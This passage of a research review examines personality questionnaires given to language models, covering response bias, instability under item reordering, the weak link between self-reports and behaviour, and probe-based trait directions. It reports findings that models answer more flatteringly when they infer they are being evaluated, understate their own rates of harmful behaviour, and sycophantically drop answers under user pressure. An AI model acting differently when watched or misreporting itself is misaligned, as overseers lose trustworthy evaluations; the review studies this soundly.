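| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Apart from extraversion, this is how someone might answer to make a good impression, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. It differs from the bias b, a general lean towards agreeing, which would tend to push agreeableness and neuroticism in the same direction. Reverse-keyed items don't remove it, because a respondent who wants to look good has to agree with "Sympathize with others' feelings" and disagree with "Feel little concern for others", exactly as a truly agreeable respondent would. Meyer and colleagues' method attributes both respondents' answers to the trait.

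Post-training appears to cause much of the models' tendency to score high on desirable traits. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training (post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless) systematically shifted scores towards those traits. The models may also be reacting to the test itself. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave more flattering answers when they could infer that they were being evaluated.

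One way to measure the effect is to ask for it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) has a model answer as each of many personas, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a good impression. The effect size for a trait is

d = mean shift / standard deviation of the shifts,

with the sign flipped for neuroticism, so that a positive d always means a more flattering answer. This shows how far a model can fake when told to. It can't show whether the "honest" answers were already polished.

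In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian and found high neuroticism in almost all of them, unlike the flattering profile found in English-language studies. Because the language, questionnaires and prompt all differed, it's hard to say which mattered.

### How stable are the scores?

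Fedorinina and colleagues ran each questionnaire three times at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Big Five scores hardly changed, though anxiety and depression scores did. But the items and their order were the same each time. A more demanding test would change something that shouldn't affect the scores, such as the order of the items.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, used a set of tests called PERSIST to measure how much models' answers change when questionnaire items are reordered. They gave 25 open models the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a questionnaire on darker traits such as narcissism, with the items in 250 different orders. The models answered one item at a time, with their earlier answers still in context, at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness. Even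 in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item varied with a standard deviation above 0.3.

A model that answers an item with 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that item. If items varied independently, the mean of nine items would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Among people, agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.72, so this much variation wouldn't matter much for telling people apart. It matters more for comparing models. The three OpenAI models, for example, score 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 on agreeableness, and reordering the items could easily change their ranking.

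Larger models were more stable than smaller ones, but in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording the items caused more variation than reordering them. Asking models to reason step by step before answering usually made their answers vary more from run to run, apparently because they arrived at different justifications each time, even though they tended to become more confident in each answer.

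This bears on whether "personality" is the right word. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) lists six criteria that psychologists expect personality traits to meet, and concludes that language models fully meet none of them. Traits are internal, stable over time and consistent across situations; they differ between individuals, influence behaviour, and usefully summarise it. For some of these criteria, however, the evidence the paper reviews is mixed or thin, which is more a reason to suspend judgement than to rule traits out. Some of the evidence against consistency also comes from models that researchers had told to play a different character, and a person who followed that instruction would change their answers too. The PERSIST results are better evidence against consistency, because the order of the questions should not affect a trait such as agreeableness.

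### Do models just recognise what the items measure?

A single model's answers often look coherent, with high answers to all the agreeableness items and low answers to all the neuroticism items. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) investigated where this coherence comes from. They measured it as the share of variance in a model's item answers that depends on the item's trait. This share averaged .492 on the BFI across eight open models, compared with about .093 if the items were assigned to traits at random.

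Song and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside the questionnaire, using 104 real queries, such as requests for advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people completed trait questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, which linked some replies to particular traits. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model found each reply. If a model had a general leaning towards agreeableness, replies linked to agreeableness should have had similar probabilities. But the trait linked to a reply explained no more of the variance in probability than chance.

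The probability of a reply depends heavily on its length and wording, which could hide a real effect of the trait in this test. When Song and colleagues scored the replies by people's ratings instead, they did find a weak structure for values such as benevolence and power. So the replies contain some information, at least about values, that the models' probabilities don't reflect.

They explain the coherence by arguing that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. The link to agreeableness is obvious in "Has a forgiving nature" but not in a reply about whether to bring one's girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend. When asked whether an item or reply measured a given trait or value, models scored .83 on the BFI and .09 on the replies, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

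To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, changing "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the rewritten BFI, the share of variance explained by the trait fell from .492 to .241, and it fell in all eight models. Recognition does seem to produce much of the coherence, but the rewritten items may also be poorer measures, since many talkative people would say the new wording doesn't describe them.

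Instruction tuning may strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues gave a questionnaire on values to four pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning raised the share of variance explained by the value from .417 to .613 on the original items, but left it about the same on the rewritten ones (.453 and .447). Four pairs are too few for much confidence, and the BFI results showed no such consistent pattern.

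Recognition can't be the whole explanation, however. A model could recognise "forgiving" as a word about agreeableness and still give either a high or a low answer, so something else must make default models give the high one.

### Better models, better items and assigned characters

The evidence is mixed on whether response bias is a problem of weak models. The median model in Meyer and colleagues' sample had only 7.5 billion parameters. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with model size (−.14 to −.25), and none of these correlations was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models provide stronger evidence that more capable models are less biased. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Newer models may show even less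 bias.

Less response bias won't necessarily make the scores more informative. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models also gave more flattering answers, to the point where some scores fell outside the usual human range. A very capable model could favour neither end of the scale and still produce scores that reflect only its ability to pick answers that sound good.

Another reply is that the items don't suit language models, which can't be the life of the party or leave their belongings around. Zierahn and colleagues' 244-model study did find that adapted items could describe models adequately, while the original human items could not. But the 3% figure and the four collapsed traits came from the best questionnaire the study found. Tosato and colleagues also adapted items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, and the answers varied as much as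 before.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily. Of these, 240 were ordinary rating items, about half reverse-keyed. The answers of 25 models formed five factors (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity), each with an alpha of at least .93. Default models can therefore differ reliably in how they describe themselves when the items are about chatbot behavior.

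It's less clear what these differences mean. Contreras kept only the 100 rating items that fitted the factors well, so the final scales may be less balanced than the original pool. When models chose among four courses of action in scenarios on the same topic, their ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items. Their self-descriptions also correlated only very weakly with human raters' judgments of their replies.

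Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) show in *Machine individuality* that models do differ in ways that have nothing to do with response bias. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how concrete each word is. They split every rating into what the models agree on, a model's general lean towards high or low ratings, its particular view of that word, and noise. The particular view accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. A model's peculiarities on one scale also helped to predict its peculiarities on the others. So the 3% figure for Big Five questionnaires doesn't mean that all models are the same underneath.

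The best reply draws on the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, who assigned characters to their models. They used the same questionnaire as Meyer and colleagues, in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Response bias lowers alpha on such a scale, so the reliabilities in the 0.90s must come from answers that changed with the content of the items. Both studies can be right, because Meyer and colleagues gave their models no character to play.

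*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. With assigned personas, the average alpha on the BFI was between .79 and .86 across 11 models, about the same as in people. Without personas, GPT-4o mini's answers to each item hardly varied and its alpha was about zero.

Scores under a persona prompt may show only that the model can predict how such a person would fill in a questionnaire. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a man, an old person or someone on the political left. The models' scores on a values questionnaire usually shifted in the same direction as the real differences between groups in a European survey, but the probabilities of their replies to user queries did not.

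### Which scores are left to explain?

Trait-related beliefs or mechanisms can explain very little of how default models rank on a standard personality questionnaire. Most of the variation in scores is response bias, and reordering the items could change much of the rest. An internal direction that separates the "neurotic" models from the "calm" ones might well represent a preference for high numbers rather than neuroticism.

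Most default models share a flattering profile in English, which post-training strengthens and which a lean towards one end of the scale doesn't explain. The profile could come from a belief that good assistants are kind and calm, a real disposition, or a learned habit of giving the nicest answer to any item that is obviously about character. A habit should weaken when it is no longer obvious what the items measure, while a disposition should also show up in conversations where nobody asks the model about itself.

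Changes in scores under a persona prompt are the most promising place to look for a mechanism, because they are large, they follow the content of the items, and the researcher knows what caused them. Researchers still have to explain how a few adjectives in a prompt can change the answers to hundreds of items.

In either case, researchers should report the forward and reverse means separately. Suppose that steering raises a model's forward mean on agreeableness from 3.5 to 4.1 and its raw reverse mean from 2.5 to 3.1. The trait estimate stays at 3.5, while the bias rises from 0 to 0.6. The same intervention would have looked like a large gain in agreeableness if the questionnaire had used only forward-keyed items.

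## Do trait scores predict what a model does?

A model with a real disposition to be agreeable should act agreeably even when nobody is asking about its personality. To test this, several groups have given models a questionnaire and a task. Scores for broad traits such as the Big Five mostly don't correlate with how the models behave in the task.

### Card games, dilemmas and stereotypes

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, first looked at how trait scores change during training. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (roughly, self-control in pursuing goals) to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They asked each question 27 times, varying the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation).

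Post-training makes a model look as if it has a coherent personality. The tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the base models on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their Big Five answers varied 40% less. Their scores also correlated with each other more as people's do. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, whereas in base models it had no reliable relationship with neuroticism.

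To see whether it acts that way, Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models four tasks adapted from psychology.

| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Pairs words for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | How far the pairs follow stereotypes |
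| Honesty | Answers factual questions, rates its confidence, then rates it again on review | Whether confidence matches accuracy and stays consistent |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposite opinion | Whether it changes its answer |

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone should produce only about 5% at the usual threshold, so trait scores and behaviour were sometimes related. But only 52% of the significant associations went in the direction expected from research on people, such as extraverts taking more risks, and chance would give 50%. Overall, the relationships did not fit what the traits mean. Qwen3 235B was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. The results for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) could be explained by chance.

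This is a weak test. Within each model, only the temperature, the seed and the system prompt changed, so a stable trait score has little variation to correlate with anything. Persona prompts are a better test because they change the scores a lot. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then used logistic regression to guess from the scores whether the persona was in the prompt. A typical coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by e^3.95, or about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. The largest sycophancy coefficient across three ways of writing the persona was 0.32. A persona with high self-regulation also changed the questionnaire scores but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

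One could object that an agreeable person doesn't have to give up a moral opinion whenever someone disagrees. Agreeableness may be too broad a trait to predict this particular act well.

### Asking about the act itself

Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour is designed to predict particular acts. It holds that people act on intentions, and that an intention depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel to do it (the subjective norm), and how far they think they can do it (perceived behavioural control). A good question about an intention specifies the target, action, context and time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47, whereas the correlation for broad traits is rarely above .20.

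*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by several of the same researchers as *The Personality Illusion*, used this theory to test whether the problem lay in the models or the questionnaire. A Big Five item might ask whether the model is generally cautious, while the specific questionnaire asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game.

The design varied three things, with two options for each:

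- the questionnaire, which was either the Big Five or the theory of planned behaviour;
- the setting, with questionnaire and task in the same conversation or in separate ones;
- the source of variation, which was either 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt or 30 character descriptions.

The researchers ran this on the same four tasks with 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Each task had two policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. A model answered the specific questions about one policy at a time, and the researchers scored how well its behaviour fitted that policy. The 27 combinations and two policies gave 54 observations per model and task. The researchers calculated the correlation within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

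| Task | Specific measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | +.67 | +.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | +.47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | +.22 | +.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of +.40 with behavior on the three tasks other than the implicit-bias task, about as high as in people. The best Big Five correlations on the same three tasks were +.06 to +.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. The models differed a lot, from +.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

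The comparison favours the specific questions because they mention a policy and Big Five items don't. Models tend to adopt a policy they have just answered questions about, and the scoring then rewards them for following it. The researchers accept this asymmetry because they wanted to test specificity, but some of the +.40 may arise just because the questions suggested a policy to the models.

A further check compares each model with itself under the two policies, A and B, in otherwise identical conditions:

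change in answer = answer about A − answer about B,

change in behaviour = behaviour after A − behaviour after B.

If the answers carry information about behaviour, larger changes in the answers should go with larger changes in behaviour. The correlation between these changes was +.46 for risk-taking, stronger than the original correlation, and −.02 for sycophancy.

### Common cause or priming?

A model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour can agree for two reasons. In common-cause coupling, a stable state of the model shapes both. In context priming, the questionnaire is still in the conversation when the task begins, and what the model has just read and written shapes its behaviour. Similarly, someone who has just told a friend "I never back down" may argue more stubbornly for the next few minutes than they normally would.

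There is an underlying state to look for only if the trait scores and the behavior have a common cause. Priming would rely on whatever mechanism the network uses to stay consistent with earlier text, and that mechanism could produce stubbornness in one conversation and deference in the next.

Separate conversations help to distinguish the two because the model can no longer see its answers. A link that depends on priming should disappear, while one that comes from a stable state should survive. (The two conversations still share a system prompt, so a surviving link need not come from the model alone.)

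For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in the two settings (a correlation of +.59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02). For Qwen3 235B, the correlation between behaviour in the two settings was −.96, so the conditions in which it deferred least in one setting were those in which it deferred most in the other. Several models almost never gave in to the user when the questionnaire was in the conversation, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time without it. This is hard to explain except by priming.

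Honesty looks like the best candidate for a common cause, but its average correlation of +.53 depends mainly on Llama 3.3 70B (+.97), Qwen3 235B (+.95) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (+.86). Seven other models had correlations of .15 or less. Because the two honesty policies (giving well-calibrated confidence ratings and keeping one's confidence stable) aren't opposites, a model could also get a high correlation just by preferring one policy and happening to do better at it.

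The negative correlation for implicit bias also survived. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to state unbiased intentions without removing the stereotypes, which would make training the common cause of both. This seems plausible, but the scoring method could be a simpler explanation. Suppose a model always rates "sort without bias" 5 and "go with your first association" 2, and always sorts in a moderately stereotyped way. Its behaviour fits the policy it rated lower, so the correlation is negative even though neither its intentions nor its bias changed. When the researchers compared matched pairs of policies, a stronger intention to avoid bias went with slightly more bias (+.16), but this link was much weaker than the −.66 correlation.

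With the tasks pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Assigning characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't restore the link in any model that had lost it. The correlation for honesty fell from +.53 to +.38. As in Han and colleagues' experiment, a persona changed what models said about themselves much more reliably than what they did.

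Some evidence from inside the network also counts against a shared state behind self-reports and behavior, at least for risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the directions that change what a model reports are nearly perpendicular to those that change what it does.

### Questions written for chatbots

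Questionnaires written for humans may ask about the wrong traits for language models. Contreras tested this possibility with the 100-item questionnaire on chatbot habits. Its five factors were reliable but had little relation to how people rated the models' replies. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models rated all of them.

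Human and machine ratings of a model's behaviour correlated at .51 on average, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. However, the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09. Guardedness is the strongest example because people rated it more reliably than the other four traits, yet their ratings correlated with self-reports at −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

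Verbosity was the one factor on which self-report and human ratings converged, with a correlation of .40. Because unreliable ratings pull a correlation towards zero, Contreras corrected for this:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings).

The self-reports were almost perfectly reliable, but the ratings had a reliability of .31. Correcting for this raises the correlation from .40 to about .71. However, with only 25 models, the uncertainty interval around the original .40 includes zero. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). It seems to reflect unrequested extras, such as offers of further help, more than length.

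Checking a questionnaire only against a language model's ratings could hide how weakly it predicts human ratings. Self-reported responsiveness, a broad factor for being a good assistant, correlated .53 with the machine ratings but only .18 with the human ones.

Attitude scales don't predict behaviour any better. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They paired each test with a task people might give a chatbot: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas.

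Models' scores on the different tests correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47). But the correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative for all three constructs, and models that scored as less sexist or racist tended to behave worse on those constructs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled reference letters for women with praise for their warmth, a stereotype that can count against them in hiring.

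Jung and colleagues suggest that openly offensive items, such as "Women are too easily offended", trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. That would explain why the scores are consistent with one another but not with behaviour. However, the study used only one task per construct, and counting stereotyped words is a fairly crude measure of sexism.

### Would averaging over many acts help?

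The best defence of trait scores is that they also predict single acts badly in people. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes a study that correlated the Big Five with 200 everyday behaviours. For the ten behaviours most closely related to each trait, the average correlation was only .18 for emotional stability and .36 for extraversion. Compared with those figures, +.06 for a card game is not such a dramatic failure.

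Traits are supposed to predict averages. Suppose each act has a correlation of r with the trait score and any two acts have a correlation of ρ with each other. Then the correlation between the score and the average of n acts is

R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If a trait score correlates .20 with a single act (r = .20) and acts correlate .10 with each other (ρ = .10), the score correlates .53 with the average of 20 acts. Averaging partly cancels out the luck and circumstances of each occasion and keeps what the acts share. *How Stable, Really?* reports this pattern in Fleeson's studies of people. But a very weak correlation stays weak even after averaging. With r = .06 and the same ρ, the correlation is only .16 for 20 acts and could not exceed .19 for any number of acts.

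One result weakly supports this defence. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* averaged each model's scores and behaviour over all conditions and found that models with higher neuroticism took fewer risks, as people with higher neuroticism do, with a standardised coefficient of .63. But the study had only 11 models and tested eight combinations of trait and task, and models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

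Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents, which means using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. From each record they extracted up to 318 features of what the agent did and how it wrote, and removed the estimated effects of the task and of the software running the agent. They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Models therefore have lasting behavioural tendencies, even if these aren't the Big Five.

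The features formed six factors, including planfulness, which means stating what to do next at almost every step. Zhao and colleagues matched four of the factors to Big Five traits and compared them with the models' questionnaire scores. Planfulness correlated with conscientiousness at .12, and an "energetic" style with extraversion at .07. Cooperative language correlated with agreeableness at −.20, although a positive correlation was expected. Zhao and colleagues report that such correlations are usually about .30 in people.

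Judging from the reported p-values, roughly 65 models had questionnaire scores, so each correlation has a margin of error of about ±.25. Any one of the four pairs could still have a true correlation of .30, but it's unlikely that all four do. Some pairs are also loosely matched. For example, writing "Great, I can see" isn't much like being the life of the party. Most of the difference between default models on the Big Five is response bias, so the null result may be better evidence about the questionnaire than about whether models have traits.

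Smaller comparisons also show that models' behaviour is stable but that their self-reports describe it poorly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured behaviour in concrete scenarios. Two independent halves of the scenarios gave almost the same profile of a model (a correlation of .933), but these profiles differed from the model's questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered 23 multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour on everyday tasks. Their answers matched their actual most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

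That is better than chance, but it may not be self-knowledge. If most models behave alike, a model could do this well by describing a typical chatbot. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this by having models predict how often they would behave a certain way in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure in each school subject. Across nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, predictions based on a description of the situation had an average correlation of only +.04 with measured behaviour. Letting the models see the exact test questions raised this to +.24.

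When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", also with the exact questions, the correlation was +.28. For other models' predictions about themselves, it was higher, at +.35. When the question came with only a description of the situation, models consistently predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points.

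So the answers seem to come mostly from a general picture of AI assistants, with some flattery added when the question is about "you". If models share that picture, it would explain why their personality profiles are so alike and why we learn so little about a particular model from its profile.

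## Do language models represent personality traits internally?

A language model can represent personality traits internally even if its description of itself comes mostly from a general picture of AI assistants. It learned to continue stories about both shy and bold people, which it would do badly if it could not distinguish them. Researchers usually look for these representations by training probes on the model's activations.

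### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a trait, but that information is often in the prompt too. Hsu and colleagues gave 243 made-up Big Five profiles to Qwen 14B Instruct, and a probe recovered the traits almost perfectly (an average correlation of .996), which shows that its activations retained information from the prompt.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for several traits of AI agents, including eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks. The probes for these two traits read the same layer and explained almost the same share of the variance (.792 and .795). Steering with the tool-use direction raised tool calls from 1.34 to 4.26 per scenario. Steering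 with the risk direction made the model ask the user fewer questions, but the model didn't do anything else instead.

This doesn't prove that the network ignores information about risk, because the direction that best predicts a trait may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is the trait plus some noise, and a second coordinate is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the trait exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But a rise in the trait changes only the first coordinate, so steering should add (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also lower the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the trait.

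### Predicting six questionnaires from one

Hsu and colleagues asked whether language models have learned how human traits correlate, and whether the models' activations reflect those correlations. They used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires had 114 items and 16 subscales in total, and covered empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, independence from others, life satisfaction and loneliness.

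The researchers put one student's answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and had the model answer the other six as that student. They repeated this for every student, using each questionnaire in turn as the source. They tested 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned.

A model that sees only a student's Big Five answers can't look up how lonely the student is. It has to rely on some general connection, such as extraverts being less lonely. Hsu and colleagues therefore compared the correlations between subscales in the models' predictions with those in the students' real answers. They fitted a line:

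model correlation = intercept + slope × human correlation.

With an intercept of zero and a slope of 1.5, a human correlation of .40 corresponds to a model correlation of .60. The slopes ran from about 0.5 in the smallest models to 1.53 in Qwen 14B Instruct, so small models made the connections between traits too weak and large ones made them too strong. Larger models also matched the human pattern of correlations more closely. In Qwen 14B Instruct, the model's correlations and the human ones correlated at .81.

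This exaggeration might mean that models answer less noisily than people, since noise weakens correlations. When Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations between whole questionnaires for unreliability, as Contreras did for verbosity, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. With all 16 subscales, however, the same correction gave slopes of 0.62 to 0.92, so the exaggeration disappeared. They attribute this to the two-item Big Five subscales, some of which have very low alphas that make the corrected human correlations too large. Slopes rise again to 1.22–1.36 when only subscales with an alpha of at least .80 are used, but there are only five of these. It's therefore hard to tell whether large models exaggerate the human correlations or merely answer more consistently than people.

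### Do the trait directions match human traits?

For each of the 16 subscales, Hsu and colleagues computed a trait direction as the difference between a model's activations when the prompt contained high answers on that subscale and when it contained low ones. They randomized the answers on the other subscales and recorded the activations while the model answered 20 open questions, such as how it spends a weekend.

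They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a network organises traits as they are organised in people, traits that tend to occur together in people should have directions with a high cosine similarity. The match between the cosines and the human correlations was .66 in Qwen 14B Instruct, .42 in Qwen 7B Instruct and .37 in Llama 8B Instruct. It was close to zero in smaller models, and no base model exceeded .14.

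The figure of .66 comes from the layer with the best match, and a layer at a fixed depth gave .51. Similar wording can't explain much of the match, since controlling for the similarity of the items' texts changed it by less than .03 in every model. The backgrounds in the prompts were random, so loneliness had no systematic connection with happiness, and the overlap between the directions probably comes from the network. In real data, lonely students tend to be unhappy too, so a "loneliness" direction would pick up some unhappiness.

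However, models don't seem to need this organisation to reproduce human correlations. Qwen 14B Base had a match of only .13, yet its answers exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. A better match went with a higher slope across the seven instruction-tuned models (a correlation of .90), but hardly at all across the seven base models (.17). Base models may produce their answers in a different way, or this method of finding directions may not suit them, since it relies on the model answering open questions in character.

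### The gap between probes and answers

Hsu and colleagues also trained probes on nine of the models to predict the student's real answer from the activations just before the model gave its own. In Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 predictions across questionnaires were statistically significant, although the average correlation with the students' real scores was only .29. They then calculated a slope for the probes' predictions, as they had for the models' own answers.

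| Model | Slope of the probe's predictions | Slope of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B Base | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 1.77 | 1.53 |

The probe slopes are high in every model, while the slopes of the answers depend heavily on model size. Hsu and colleagues say in their full paper that the measurements don't identify what produces the difference, so the gap doesn't establish that small models represent how traits go together but fail to express it. Their conference abstract was less cautious and attributed differences in output mainly to how models read out their representations.

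One reason for caution is that the probe method itself inflates slopes. When the researchers ran the same probe analysis on simulated data with a true slope of 1, they recovered slopes between 1.03 and 1.56, with higher slopes for noisier data. Subtracting an estimate of this inflation from the real models' probe slopes leaves values between −0.09 and +0.66. These adjusted values still correlate with the slopes of the models' answers (.88), but the noise estimate comes from a different analysis and is only approximate.

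Another problem is that a model has to pick a whole number, whereas a probe can predict 3.4. When the researchers rounded the probes' predictions, the average slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, which is below the average for the models' own answers (1.01). Because rounding reverses the gap between the probes and the answers, the gap is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

A tiny model's probe may also do so well because the researchers trained the probes on real students' answers. If the activations just preserve the extraversion answers from the prompt, the probe can learn from the training data that extraverted students are less lonely. The probe would then be making the inference, and the network might not be. Pairing activations with the wrong students reduced the slope from 1.70 to 0.25 in Llama 8B Instruct, so the activations do contain information about each student, but they would contain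 it whether the network or the probe made the inference.

Hsu and colleagues say they haven't shown mediation, so the prompt may affect the model's answers by some route other than these directions. They also tried steering Llama 8B Instruct. In one run, the pattern of changes across subscales weakly resembled the human correlations (.28). In another, which used a different kind of direction, the resemblance was .14 and not statistically significant.

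### Do models summarise a person first?

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose an account of what happens between the prompt and the answer. They gave larger models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 Big Five items. The models then predicted each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, covering topics such as stress, anxiety and resilience. The correlations in the predictions closely followed those in the human data (R² above .88) but were again too strong, with a slope of 1.42 for Gemini.

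Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to noise in human answers. When they kept only the 309 participants who had taken their time, the human correlations grew stronger by a factor of only about 1.08. Adding random noise to a model's predictions reduced its slope from 1.55 to 1.12, but noise would weaken correlations whatever had made them strong. Noise probably explains some of the exaggeration, but these tests don't show that it explains most of it.

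Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Liu and colleagues found two stages in this reasoning. A model first turns the 20 numbers into a short description of a person, such as someone sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic. It then uses this description to work out how the person would answer each item.

To see which items the traces relied on, they had other language models read each trace and estimate how much weight it gave to each of the 20 items. They compared these weights with those of a statistical model trained on the human data. The two sets of weights agreed almost perfectly when added up by trait (.98), but only weakly item by item (.21). The traces make little distinction, for example, between the items that measure neuroticism.

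The models may not really work this way, because a trace is text that a model writes and may be a plausible justification for an answer that the network reached in some other way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how often this happens. Their item weights have the same problem because they also come from what the trace mentions.

Better evidence comes from testing the summaries directly. Models given only a summary produced much the same pattern of correlations as models given the scores, although their predictions for individuals were less accurate. Models given both did best. So a summary preserves most of the useful information, and it affects the answers when a researcher supplies it. This doesn't show that a model used its own summary in the original task, where it also had the numbers. A researcher could test this by editing the summary halfway through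 a trace, say from "prone to worry" to "calm", and checking whether the answers change while the numbers stay the same.

Hsu and colleagues' models chose a number without writing any reasoning first, and the larger ones still reproduced the human pattern, so a written summary can't be essential. These models might compress the person into a few traits internally, and the trait directions would be a natural place for such a summary. Neither study tested this.

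### Directions from fictional characters

Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain every answer. They calculated each character's Big Five scores from the answers and used the explanations as a description of the character. They then put each description into a prompt with one of ten questions, some personal (describe a difficult decision) and some not (name the primary colours), and recorded the model's activations. For each trait, they used regression to find a direction in every layer that predicted the characters' scores.

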